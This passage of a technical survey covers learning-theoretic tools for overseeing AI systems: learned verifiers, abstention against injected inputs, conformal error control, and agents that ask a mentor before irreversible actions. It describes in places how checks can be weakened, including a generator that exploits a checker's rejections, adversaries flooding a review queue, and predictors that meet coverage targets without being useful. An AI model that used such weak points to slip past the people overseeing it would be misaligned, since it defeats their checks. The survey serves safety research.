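Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, had already shown that a KWIK learner allowed one mistake can admit ignorance far less often. With 1,024 rules, their learner says "I don't know" whenever at least 32 surviving rules disagree with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. Each admission removes at least 32 rules, so there can be at most 32 before the first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, and the enumeration algorithm then needs fewer than 32 further admissions. This lowers the limit on total admissions from 1,023 to 64, and a refined version lowers it to about 45.

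For checkers, Balcan and colleagues ask how few errors are possible in total if at most k of them may be soundness errors. They define a version of the Littlestone dimension that gives the exact answer for every class and every k. For any class of 1,024 verifiers, their general bound works out as follows:

| Soundness errors allowed | Most errors of both kinds combined |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
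| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 10 |

Allowing one soundness error achieves most of the reduction in total errors, but individual classes can behave quite differently. Suppose a planning system can propose 30 common steps, of which 10 are unsafe, and 1,000 rare steps, of which one is unsafe. An adversary can force a strict checker to make 1,019 errors. If the checker may make one soundness error, the total falls to 21, and it stays at 21 if the checker may make up to ten. Allowing 11 lowers the total to 11, but all of those errors may be unsafe steps that the checker passed.

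*Verify to Amplify* also includes an infinite class, based on geometry in d dimensions, for which a checker limited to fewer than d − 1 soundness errors can keep rejecting correct steps forever. If the checker is allowed d − 1 soundness errors, it makes at most d − 1 errors in total.

Overseers who can put a price on each kind of error don't need to set an error allowance. In the class of 1,024 plans, the lowest worst-case cost is the smaller of the cost of one soundness error and 1,023 times the cost of a completeness error. If rejecting a safe plan wastes $50 of a reviewer's time, strict checking is worthwhile when passing the unsafe plan would cost more than $51,150, as it would if that plan could do catastrophic harm.

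### Learning verifiers from random proofs

The 2026 results build on a 2025 paper by Balcan, Blum and colleagues, *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. That paper also assumes that the class contains a perfect verifier, but it draws problems at random from a fixed distribution. It counts the training examples a verifier needs before use, rather than the errors the verifier makes while learning.

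In the easiest case, the chains of reasoning are random too, and an expert has marked the first wrong step in each. With 1,024 candidate verifiers, about 1,150 examples are enough to find, with 99% confidence, one that is wrong on at most 1% of new chains. The guarantee fails once the verifier's feedback reaches the system that writes the chains. If a language model is told that step 5 is wrong and rewrites it, the new chain no longer comes from the distribution on which the verifier was trained.

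The 2025 paper therefore also considers verifiers that, for most problems, must reject every faulty chain, wherever it comes from. If each problem has only a few correct proofs and a trusted "gold standard" reasoner supplies all of them, the same 1,150 or so training problems are enough. The first step in a chain that departs from the known proofs serves as an example of a wrong step. But the verifier also rejects any valid proof that the trusted reasoner would not have produced.

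If problems have many correct proofs and the learner sees only one random proof per problem, learning a verifier that is always sound can take a number of examples proportional to |H|, even without an adversary. Intersection-closed classes are again an exception. In the paper's example, there is one problem, and each of the 1,024 verifiers rejects a different group of proofs. After 256 correct proofs, at least 768 groups remain unseen, and any of them could be the faulty one. A useful verifier should accept at least half of the correct proofs, so it must accept some from at least 256 unseen groups. It then has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty proof.

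### When a rejected step leads to another attempt

Rejecting a correct step may do little harm if the system can try again. Suppose a language model has a 50% chance of getting each step right and a solution takes 20 steps. On its own, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting the whole solution right. With a perfect checker and up to 16 attempts at each step, it succeeds more than 99% of the time.

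*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan et al.) extends this to learned checkers. The combined system outputs either a solution or "I don't know", and the checker's soundness errors determine how often a solution is wrong. Suppose there are 1,024 verifiers in the class and the target for the checker's combined error rate is at most 5%. A strict checker may need about 164,000 problems in the first stage of training, and the system then never outputs a wrong solution. If the checker is allowed one soundness error while it learns, about 7,200 problems are enough, and the system outputs a wrong solution for at most about 0.1% of problems. The 0.1% bound holds only with high probability, and only if new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.

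Rejecting correct steps can still cause harm indirectly. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves normally until the checker rejects a correct step, then proposes one particular wrong step half the time. A perfect verifier never triggers this behaviour, so a checker that learns only from a perfect verifier's records will almost never have seen that wrong step. Unless such a checker rejects a substantial share of correct steps, its rate of soundness errors can be higher, by a factor proportional to the VC dimension, than that of a checker trained on the consequences of its own errors. Developers should therefore let the checker make mistakes during training, with an expert watching, and include what the generator does next in the training data.

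### What strict checking asks of reviewers

The bound of 1,023 wrongful rejections covers the whole life of the system. Over a million requests, that is about 0.1%, which many overseers would accept to avoid ever approving a bad request. But a human has to supply the correct answer each time, and at 100 checks a week, 1,023 answers take a little over ten weeks. With roughly a million rules instead of 1,024, the worst case would take about 200 years. Strict checking is therefore realistic for small classes, or for larger ones with a helpful structure, such as a list of separately permitted actions.

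Those answers also have to be right, because a single wrong verdict eliminates the correct rule, and the remaining rules may then all pass something harmful. If each reviewer verdict independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the correct rule has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of surviving 1,023 verdicts.

Li and colleagues handle random noise by having the learner ask repeatedly and average the answers. Their bound requires about 1,060 answers to estimate, within 5 percentage points and with 99% confidence, how often reviewers would approve one type of request. Averaging does not help if the reviewers all share a mistaken view. Balcan and colleagues list noisy human feedback, classes with no perfect verifier, and efficient computation as open problems. Taylor and colleagues had already identified the last two as gaps in 2016.

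## Abstaining when deployment data change

Balcan and colleagues designed their strict checkers on the assumption that an adversary chooses every input, which is too pessimistic for many deployed systems. When a company opens its approval system to customers in a new country, for example, most requests may still resemble last year's, while an unknown share is unlike anything in the training data. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) model this kind of partial shift in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Their learner may abstain, and an abstention counts against it only if the input was ordinary.

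### Ordinary and injected inputs

Before the first round, the adversary picks a distribution for the ordinary inputs and a rule from the hypothesis class that gives the correct answer to every input. In each round, the adversary either injects an input of its choice or lets a fresh one be drawn from the distribution. The learner answers yes or no, or abstains, and is never told which kind of input it received. Every error counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs, where they are unnecessary.

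Goel and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who declines to diagnose symptoms outside her knowledge and a self-driving car that returns control to the driver in unfamiliar weather. Abstaining is right in both cases, so the model does not penalise it. There is no limit on the number of injected inputs, and the guarantees are the same whether 1% or 90% of inputs are unfamiliar.

If the whole population changes, every input counts as injected. The limit on errors still holds, but the learner may then abstain on everything. Abstentions that the model does not penalize can take up much of the overseers' time in practice. If each one goes to a human and the overseers can review 100 a week, an attacker can fill the queue with strange requests, and the theorems do not limit the number of these abstentions. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable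 and Noisy Settings*, points out that the learner cannot calculate how many of its abstentions were needless, because it receives no information about which inputs were ordinary.

Goel and colleagues show that, for cut-off rules on a risk score, an enumeration algorithm that abstains whenever the rules consistent with past data disagree makes at most 2 ln T needless abstentions in expectation, or about 28 over a million requests. The same algorithm fails on a slightly richer class, in which each rule approves only the scores inside some band. If every request so far was unacceptable, a narrow acceptable band could still lie between any two of the scores, so a learner that may never err has to abstain on every new one. A learner does better if it risks refusing a score that lies between two unacceptable ones, because an error would reveal where the band is.

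The halving algorithm fails if we run it on a long finite list of rules in place of an infinite class, because the list closely approximates the class only on ordinary inputs. On an injected input, every rule on the list may be wrong.

### An algorithm for a known distribution

The best algorithm so far comes from a November 2026 paper by Blanchard and colleagues. It assumes that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, though not the correct answers. Overseers might estimate that distribution from a large store of unlabelled requests, provided nobody had injected anything into the store. The algorithm measures how much the surviving rules leave open:

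1. Keep a list of the rules that no error has ruled out so far.
2. Imagine k fresh ordinary inputs, and find the probability that the rules on the list can still label them in all 2^k possible ways. Do this for every k from 0 to the VC dimension d, multiply each probability by β^k, and add up the results. The total, Θ, measures the remaining uncertainty. Overseers choose the number β beforehand.
3. When an input arrives, work out what Θ would become if the correct answer were yes, and what it would become if the answer were no.
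4. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, abstain. Otherwise give the answer with the larger value.
5. After an error, strike off the rules that gave the wrong answer.

If the rules are cut-offs and ordinary risk scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the VC dimension is 1 and Θ is 1 + β × (the width of the range that may still contain the true cut-off). With β = 1,000,000, the binary search that defeats any learner unable to abstain forces only 20 errors on this learner. The range is then less than a millionth wide, and either answer at the next midpoint would leave more than three quarters of Θ, so the learner abstains. An ordinary score has less than a one-in-a-million chance of landing in that range, so the learner will almost never abstain on one.

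### Why both kinds of error stay rare

The limit on errors follows from step 4. When the learner answers, the smaller of the two values is at most three quarters of Θ. If the answer is wrong, Θ falls to that smaller value. At the start Θ is at most (1 + β)^d, and it never drops below 1 because the correct rule always stays on the list. The number of errors is therefore at most

d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

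To bound needless abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues add the two values from step 3. The sum is at most the current Θ plus an extra term, which counts the sets of fresh inputs that the rules can still label in every possible way together with the current input. An ordinary input is also a fresh draw, so k fresh inputs and the current one form a random set of k + 1. Θ gives sets of that size β times as much weight as the extra term does, so the extra term is at most Θ/β on average. The learner abstains only if the two values sum to more than 1.5Θ, which requires the extra term to exceed Θ/2. By Markov's inequality, this happens on an ordinary input with probability at most 2/β, so the learner makes at most 2T/β needless abstentions in expectation over T rounds. The argument does not apply to injected inputs, but the learner is not penalized for abstaining on those.

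With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = T, the learner makes at most 480 errors and expects at most two needless abstentions. Each tenfold increase in β adds about 80 errors to the bound and divides the bound on needless abstentions by ten. The original algorithm of Goel and colleagues tracked one value of k at a time and had to restart its accounting whenever it moved to the next. Their theorem gives d² ln T errors and 6d needless abstentions, or about 1,400 and 60 here. They conjectured that the number of errors should grow in proportion to d rather than d², and the new result confirms it. (Heinzler's thesis corrects some inaccuracies in the original proofs.)

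The limit on errors holds in every run, not just on average, even against an adaptive adversary. The adversary must decide whether to inject an input before it sees the ordinary input that would otherwise arrive. The learner needs the correct answer only after an error, so inputs on which it abstains need no labels, but someone must still notice every error.

An overseer may find 480 errors too many, since the adversary can choose the inputs on which they happen and could save them for the most dangerous requests. Errors do much less harm in Blanchard and colleagues' own example, in which a computer program reaches a fork whose condition takes time to evaluate. The learner either waits for the result or guesses it and starts work early, and a wrong guess wastes some computation.

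The algorithm is also impractical for large classes, since calculating Θ typically takes time exponential in d. Trained agents that ask for help use tests of unfamiliarity that take much less computation but lack this guarantee.

### When nobody knows the ordinary distribution

If the distribution is unknown, the learner could estimate the probabilities in step 2 from past inputs, but an adversary can easily corrupt the estimate. For example, the learner might remove each past input and its label in turn, check whether the remaining labels determine the removed label, and record how often they do not. The adversary can inject thousands of copies of a single input. When one copy is removed, the others still determine its label, so the recorded fraction falls towards zero even though the learner knows no more about ordinary inputs than before.

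Blanchard and colleagues avoid this by counting the sets of past inputs whose labels are still open, without dividing by the number of inputs, so copies add nothing to the count. In a simple version of the method, each new input multiplies the weighted count by at most 1 + β, where β is now a small number, and each error multiplies it by at most 3/4. The count never falls below 1, so the number of errors is at most roughly proportional to βT.

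The limit on needless abstentions relies on the ordinary inputs arriving in random order. In any history, at most about 2d/β inputs would have made the learner abstain if they had come last. Each of the first i ordinary inputs is equally likely to be the latest, so the learner abstains on the latest with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Adding these bounds for i up to T limits the expected number of needless abstentions to about (2d/β) ln T. The full algorithm removes the logarithm by giving older inputs more weight.

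For any 0 ≤ α < 1, the result is on the order of T^α errors and dT^(1−α) needless abstentions. The comparison below uses d = 10 and a million requests, and its figures for an unknown distribution leave out constant factors.

| Ordinary distribution | Setting | Errors | Expected needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | β = 100 | 160 | 20,000 |
| Known | β = 10,000 | 320 | 200 |
| Known | β = 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
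| Unknown | α = 1/4 | 32 | 316,000 |
| Unknown | α = 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Unknown | α = 3/4 | 31,600 | 316 |

With constants included, the explicit bound on errors for α = 1/2 is about 6,900, not 1,000. The table still shows how much the overseers gain from knowing what ordinary traffic looks like.

No algorithm can improve on these rates for every class. In the proof, the adversary divides the run into many blocks, each with inputs from its own distribution, and picks one block at random to be the ordinary one. The blocks look alike, so the learner cannot tell which one is ordinary. Each block contains many inputs on which any answer has some chance of being wrong. If the learner answers these inputs, it makes errors throughout the run. If it abstains on them, it also abstains in the ordinary block. But the lower bound has a very small constant. For a learner limited to 10,000 needless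 abstentions in the example, it guarantees only about one error, so the best achievable result for a million requests could be much better than the figures in the table.

These results for an unknown distribution require an oblivious adversary, who must decide in advance both what to inject and when. If the adversary could react to earlier inputs, reordering the ordinary ones would change what it injects, and the argument from random order would no longer work. Blanchard and colleagues have a different algorithm for adaptive adversaries, but it covers only classes with an additional structural property. Linear classifiers have that property, and with p input variables their error bound contains a term of order p⁵(ln T)⁵. For ten variables and a million requests, that term is about 50 billion before constants, far more than the number of requests, so the bound guarantees nothing at this scale.

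If the learner sees no label after an abstention, the rates against an oblivious adversary stay the same, except that the learner makes about d(ln T)³ more needless abstentions, roughly 30,000 in the example. All of these theorems assume that some rule in the class is always right. Heinzler relaxed this assumption for cut-off rules by allowing labels that are wrong at random, but broader classes with noisy labels remain largely unexplored.

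### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a weaker guarantee that doesn't assume a correct rule or an ordinary distribution. For every sequence of inputs and answers, the error rate approaches a chosen target in the long run.

Their method builds on conformal prediction, in which a system gives a set of possible answers instead of one. For a yes/no question about a request, the set might contain "acceptable", "unacceptable" or both, and the system would send the request to a human if it contained both. A score measures how badly each answer fits the model's prediction. For the set to contain the correct answer 90% of the time, the system includes every answer whose score is no higher than the 90th percentile of the scores that correct answers received in the past. This works if past and future data are exchangeable,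 meaning that every order of the data is equally likely.

Exchangeability can fail even if the tasks stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets. Changing a model's numerical precision or its temperature, which controls how random the output is, could shift the scores and break the calibration.

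Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the percentile as it goes. Let α be the target error rate and err[t] be 1 if the correct answer in round t was outside the set, which is a miss, and 0 otherwise. In round t the system uses the percentile 1 − α[t], and afterwards it sets

α[t+1] = α[t] + γ(α − err[t]),

where γ is a small step size. A miss lowers α[t] and makes the next set larger. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers α[t] by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out nine hits.

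The proof of the long-run bound takes only a few lines:

1. If α[t] falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer. The system cannot miss, so α[t] rises again.
2. If α[t] goes above 1, the set is empty. The system must miss, so α[t] falls again.
3. A single step is smaller than γ, and α[t] therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
4. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives α[T+1] = α[1] + γ(αT − total misses). The left side is bounded, so the total number of misses must stay close to αT.

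It follows that the average error rate differs from the target by at most (max{α[1], 1 − α[1]} + γ)/(γT). If α[1] is 0.1 and γ is 0.005, this is 181/T. The error rate therefore differs from 10% by at most 1.81 percentage points over 10,000 rounds, and by at most 0.0181 over a million. The proof also gives a tighter limit on excess misses, which matter most to overseers. Because α[t] starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.005, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the rounds by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21.

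The update requires the correct answer in every round. Overseers who check only a random 1% of requests could update α[t] only after those checks. By the sampling argument from label-efficient learning, the expected number of misses in a million requests is then at most 100 × (1,000 + 21) = 102,100, or 10.2% of them.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily forecasts of stock volatility. They examined 12 stocks and showed results for four on which a fixed percentile clearly failed. One was Fannie Mae, whose volatility the fixed method failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, the error rate over roughly two-year windows stayed within chance variation of 10%.

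### Hitting the target without being useful

The bound on total misses allows them to occur consecutively. Suppose the system gets 1,800 requests right in a row. By then α[t] has risen from 0.1 to 1, and the prediction sets are nearly empty. An adversary can now cause 223 misses in a row before the sets include every possible answer again. The overall error rate is 11%, which is within the bound. Christiano's predictor exploited an average in the same way, by saving up points on trivial questions.

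A system can meet the target without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that gives the largest possible set in 90% of rounds and the smallest possible set in the other 10%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar predictor as a baseline. It alternates infinite and empty sets in a fixed cycle, so that the error rate is exactly right at the end of each cycle. For the approval system, this would mean replying "acceptable or unacceptable" to nine requests and giving no answer to the tenth. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that a correct long-run error rate does not ensure reliable sets at any particular time.

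Sublinear regret rules out such predictors. In the 2023 paper, the loss for each unit by which the set is too small is nine times the loss for each unit by which it is too large. If the right size is always half the maximum, a fixed choice of that size has zero loss, while the predictor that ignores the data has an average loss per round of 9% of the maximum size, so its regret grows linearly.

Adaptive conformal inference can also hold the error count too close to the target. Over a million rounds, the number of misses by a perfectly calibrated system with a 10% error rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 300. With the settings above, adaptive conformal inference can never be more than 181 misses away from 100,000. To stay that close, it has to make its prediction sets too large after bad luck and too small after good luck.

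Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how much slack to allow in the total number of misses. They compare each method with an ideal one that has exactly the right chance of a miss in every round, and count the rounds in which only one of the two misses. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, learning the right threshold over T rounds already produces on the order of √T such disagreements. Letting the total number of misses differ from the target by a suitable multiple of √T keeps the disagreements at that order. Allowing only a fixed difference, however long the run, makes them grow in proportion to T.

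Their remedy is to use ordinary conformal prediction and override it only when the running total of misses is about to leave the permitted range. If the total after T rounds may differ from its target by √T, for example, the system may be up to 1,000 misses above or below a target of 100,000 after a million rounds. Overrides should rarely be necessary while the data stay the same, and the long-run guarantee still holds if the data change.

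### Language models that answer or abstain

A system that abstains by returning a set of every possible answer is never counted as wrong, so abstentions lower its overall error rate. If the approval system sends half of its requests to humans and is wrong on 10% of all requests, it is wrong on 20% of the requests it decides itself. Researchers working on language models therefore often try to limit the error rate among released answers.

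This can require a lot of abstention. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calculates the minimum share of answers a model must withhold. If the model's average error is μ and the target for released answers is α, that share is (μ − α)/(1 − α), which is enough only if every withheld answer is completely wrong. For a 72-billion-parameter model with an average error of 24% on a task of finding names in text, a 10% target means withholding at least 15.6% of answers. On one set of factual questions, the minimum averages 78% across five smaller models. Kotte also reports that adaptive conformal inference missed its target in 14 of 16 tests on data from a new dataset. However, this is weak evidence against the method, because the update rule as printed makes the system release more answers after errors.

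The learner in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) receives only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each released answer. It keeps weights on 1,000 confidence thresholds, as Hedge does on rules. For each question it draws a threshold and releases the model's answer if the model's confidence meets it. It penalises thresholds heavily for wrong answers. It also penalises them lightly for abstentions, so that abstaining on everything is not the best strategy. Feedback on a released answer also applies to every other threshold that would have released it. As a result, the regret is of the same order as with full feedback, even against an adaptive adversary who does not see the current draw.

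The guarantee is loose at realistic scales. With a target error rate of 5% and 30,000 questions, the theorem limits the error rate to about 12.5% with 95% confidence if the system answers nearly everything, and the limit is higher if it abstains more. In the experiments, the error rate was usually much closer to the target than the theorem guarantees. In a simulated conversation in which GPT-5.4 answered 15,000 questions, abstention lowered the error rate among released answers from around 19% to about 11%, against a target of 10%.

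The same researchers mixed two sets of factual questions, one harder than the other, with a target error rate of 10% over 60,000 questions. When a random 80% of the questions came from the harder set, GPT-5.4's error rate was 13.8%. Whatever the mixture, the error rate was about 16% to 21% on the harder questions and 5% to 7% on the easier ones. The guarantee covers only the combined stream, so overseers who watch the overall rate could overlook a type of request on which the system is wrong three times as often as on others.

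Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object to long-run averages altogether. They imagine a hospital whose contract lets at most 5% of the answers its language model releases fail an automatic check. A cluster of failures in the first thousand answers would breach the contract, and good performance later would not undo the breach.

Their method keeps a betting account for each of 15 possible confidence thresholds and releases answers only at thresholds whose accounts have grown large enough. An account starts at 1. With a fixed bet of one half, each acceptable answer that the threshold would have released multiplies the account by 1.025, and each flagged answer multiplies it by 0.525. If a threshold really has an error rate of 5% or more, its account does not grow on average, so a large balance is strong evidence that the threshold is safe. To limit the chance of approving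 an unsafe threshold to 5% across the whole grid, an account has to reach about 490. That takes 252 acceptable answers in a row, and each flagged answer adds about 26 to the requirement. (The actual method adjusts its bets as it goes.)

With high probability, the error rate among released answers is at every moment at most 5%, plus an amount that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of releases and an allowance for drift. Unlike the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, which holds for every sequence, this bound requires that more confident answers be less likely to fail and that the model's behaviour change only slowly between scheduled resets. The method also needs the checker's verdict on every answer, including withheld ones, and it does not limit harms that the checker cannot detect.

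## Asking a mentor before irreversible actions

Most of the methods described so far keep errors rare, which may not be enough if a single error can do permanent damage. The standard example has two possible environments and two actions. In the first environment, action A leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and action B leads to 0 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it acts.

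Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent that picks A does perfectly in the first environment and loses everything in the second. Flipping a fair coin halves the expected loss in the worse environment, and no other way of choosing does better. Over 1,000 rounds, the coin-flipper loses about 500 of the 999 rewards on average. Trial and error doesn't help, because the agent learns which action was right only after the choice is permanent. A state that permanently lowers what an agent can achieve is called a trap. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid traps in every environment.

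Most theorems about agents that learn by acting avoid the problem of irreversible actions. Some assume that the agent is reset to its starting point at regular intervals, and others that it can get from any state to any other. Still others compare the agent only with what it could achieve from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as doing perfectly because all its actions there are equally bad. A smaller body of work assumes that the agent knows beforehand which actions are fatal, or has a policy known to be safe. Plaut and his co-authors let the agent ask for help instead.

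### Payoffs as chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors as well as large disasters. In each round, the agent sees an input, then either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs from all rounds is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

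Suppose the mentor's risk is one in ten million per round and the agent's is twice that. Over a million rounds, the mentor survives with probability about 90.5% and the agent with about 81.9%, so the regret is 0.086.

Sublinear regret is far too weak a goal here. If an agent has an extra risk of 1/√T per round, its average regret goes to zero as the horizon T grows. But over a million rounds, its extra risk is 0.1% per round, and its chance of surviving them all is about e^(−1,000). The goal in this model is therefore subconstant regret, meaning that the total extra chance of catastrophe goes to zero as T grows. This is possible even though the chance of a catastrophe can only accumulate during a run, because the agent knows T and chooses its settings accordingly. An agent set up for a longer run is more careful from the first round.

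The agent never observes a payoff, because people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but can rarely see how likely it was. Its only feedback comes from the mentor. When asked, the mentor reveals the action they would take on the current input and the agent takes it, so asking is exactly as safe as having the mentor act.

The mentor need not be optimal, but the guarantee is a regret bound, so it is only as good as the mentor the AI is compared with. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for a task is nearly always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that task at all.

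### Local generalization

An agent that asks for help needs some way of deciding when to ask. Bayesian approaches, including Kosoy's, do this by reasoning from a prior over possible environments. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that an action the mentor considers right for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. They call this local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on x, then for all inputs x and x′

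|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The left side compares the mentor's action on x with an action borrowed from x′. The constant L limits how quickly borrowing becomes dangerous as the distance between x and x′ grows.

Suppose each request has a risk score between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the mentor approves everything up to 0.6. An agent that has seen the mentor approve a score of 0.598 might wrongly approve one of 0.602. Because the scores differ by only 0.004, this mistake can raise the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.4 percentage points. The mentor's decisions can change abruptly, as they do here at 0.6, as long as the danger of a wrong decision grows gradually.

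Some tasks violate this assumption, at least on a naive measure of distance. Two commands to delete files may differ by one character, and only one may erase the backups. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description based on size would break the assumption. They reply that a better description would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent only needs to measure how far a new input is from those it has asked about, not to know the full description or the value of L.

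Most of the difficulty then lies in measuring the distance between inputs. If the measure places a dangerous new input near a harmless old one, the theorem no longer limits the damage. The paper compares ruling out such errors to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Experiments have tested how well agents do with imperfect detectors.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the mentor's action is always safe and any other action is always fatal, the agent must never make an error. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can achieve this in general while the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. This holds even for a policy class with finite VC dimension and a smoothed adversary, which controls only the distribution of inputs.

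### Why similar cases are not enough

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Without further restrictions, any agent that makes a sublinear number of queries has a worst-case regret that approaches its maximum of 1. The agent almost certainly fails to survive, even though the mentor would survive with certainty. This holds even if the inputs are drawn independently at random and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

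The proof divides the inputs into many sections, where learning about one gives no information about the others. For example, an agent might handle a million requests with risk scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is allowed to ask the mentor about 10,000 of them, and L is 1.

1. Divide the scores into 20,000 equal sections, and flip a coin for each to decide whether approval or refusal is right there.
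2. Make the right action perfectly safe. Make the wrong action safe at the edges of a section and steadily more dangerous towards the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 40,000. This is as steep as local generalization allows.
3. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating the assumption. A query in one section therefore says nothing about its neighbours.
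4. The agent can ask about at most 10,000 sections, so around half of the requests fall in sections where it can only guess. It gets about 250,000 of them wrong, at an average risk of 1 in 80,000.

These risks add up to 3.1, so the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−3.1), or 4%. With only 1,000 queries and 2,000 sections, the risks add up to 31, and the chance of survival is below one in ten trillion. In this construction, survival depends on the share of requests that the agent asks about. If that share goes to zero as the horizon grows, so does the chance of survival.

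The proof sets the number of sections at the geometric mean of the number of queries and the number of rounds. With too few sections, the agent could ask about all of them. With a million sections for a million requests, each would be so narrow that the wrong action would never become very dangerous, and even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least 61%.

The agent in this example fails because it makes a great many errors that each carry a small risk. It makes so many because the mentor's policy could follow any pattern of approvals and refusals. Restricting the possible patterns removes this obstacle.

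### Few errors, each at a small cost

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the adversary is smoothed. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues then combines Hedge with a test of familiarity:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and run Hedge on the list.
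2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, as in learning from few labels. Follow the answer and update Hedge's weights.
3. In the other rounds, see which action the policy drawn by Hedge proposes.
4. Search the recorded queries for a similar input on which the mentor took that same action. If there is one, take the action. Otherwise ask the mentor, follow the answer and record it.

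The words "that same action" in step 4 are essential. If the policy proposes to approve a request, the mentor's refusal of a nearly identical request does not make the proposal familiar.

Hedge limits how many errors the agent makes, while the familiarity test limits what each can cost. An agent that acts alone has always seen the mentor take the same action on an input within some threshold distance. By local generalization, an error therefore adds at most L times the threshold to the chance of catastrophe. The total extra chance is at most the sum of the extra chances in individual rounds, so

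regret ≤ (number of errors) × L × (threshold).

Let n be the number of numerical features (dimensions) that describe an input. With the paper's settings, the number of errors grows roughly like T^(1/(2n+1)), while the threshold shrinks like T^(−2/(2n+1)). The threshold shrinks faster than the number of errors grows, so their product goes to zero.

The agent also has to stop asking eventually. The bound on errors limits the number of queries on unfamiliar inputs where the agent's proposed action was wrong. If the proposal was right, the input must be further than the threshold from every earlier input of this kind with the same mentor action. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of points that far apart, so the number of these queries is limited too.

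For a class of dimension d and a smoothed adversary with parameter σ, the theorem gives

- expected regret of order (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, and
- expected queries of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between any two inputs. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, σ drops out and the adversary may choose every input exactly. (In the smoothed case, the steps of the proof give a slightly higher power of the logarithm than the theorem states.) With more than two actions, the agent can run a copy of the algorithm for each, which multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

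### What a billion rounds would buy

With T = 10⁹, a class of Littlestone dimension 1, L = 1 and one feature, the threshold is one millionth. The proof allows about 43,000 errors, each of which raises the chance of catastrophe by at most one in a million, so the regret is at most 4.3%. The agent asks the mentor at random in 3.2% of the rounds, which is T^(−1/6).

With ten features, the rate alone allows queries in T^(−1/42), or 61%, of the rounds. The regret bound contains the factor T^(−1/21), or 0.37, multiplied by log T, or about 21, which puts it far above 1. Regret here is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1 and the bound rules nothing out. There are at most 117 errors, but the threshold has grown to 0.14, so each might add 14 percentage points of risk. With the same constants, the bound would drop below 1 only after about 10⁵⁰ rounds.

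Plaut and colleagues improve on this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by allowing any suitable online learner in place of Hedge. The mentor's policy predicts the mentor perfectly, so a learner designed for the realizable case makes far fewer errors. In general, the regret is of order L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ), and when the Littlestone dimension is finite, their reduction gives a bound without the logarithm.

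| Method | Features (n) | Expected errors, at most | Added risk per error, at most | Total added risk, at most | Rounds with a random query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge version | 1 | 43,000 | 0.0001% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Hedge version | 10 | 117 | 14% | No guarantee | 61% |
| Later version | 1 | 178 | 0.003% | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| Later version | 10 | 2.6 | 15% | 39% | 39% |

The last column leaves out queries about unfamiliar inputs. There are few of these when inputs have one feature. With ten features, the proof's upper limit on such queries exceeds the number of rounds, even if no two inputs are more than a distance of 1 apart, so the agent might ask every time, which would be safe but would leave the mentor to make every decision.

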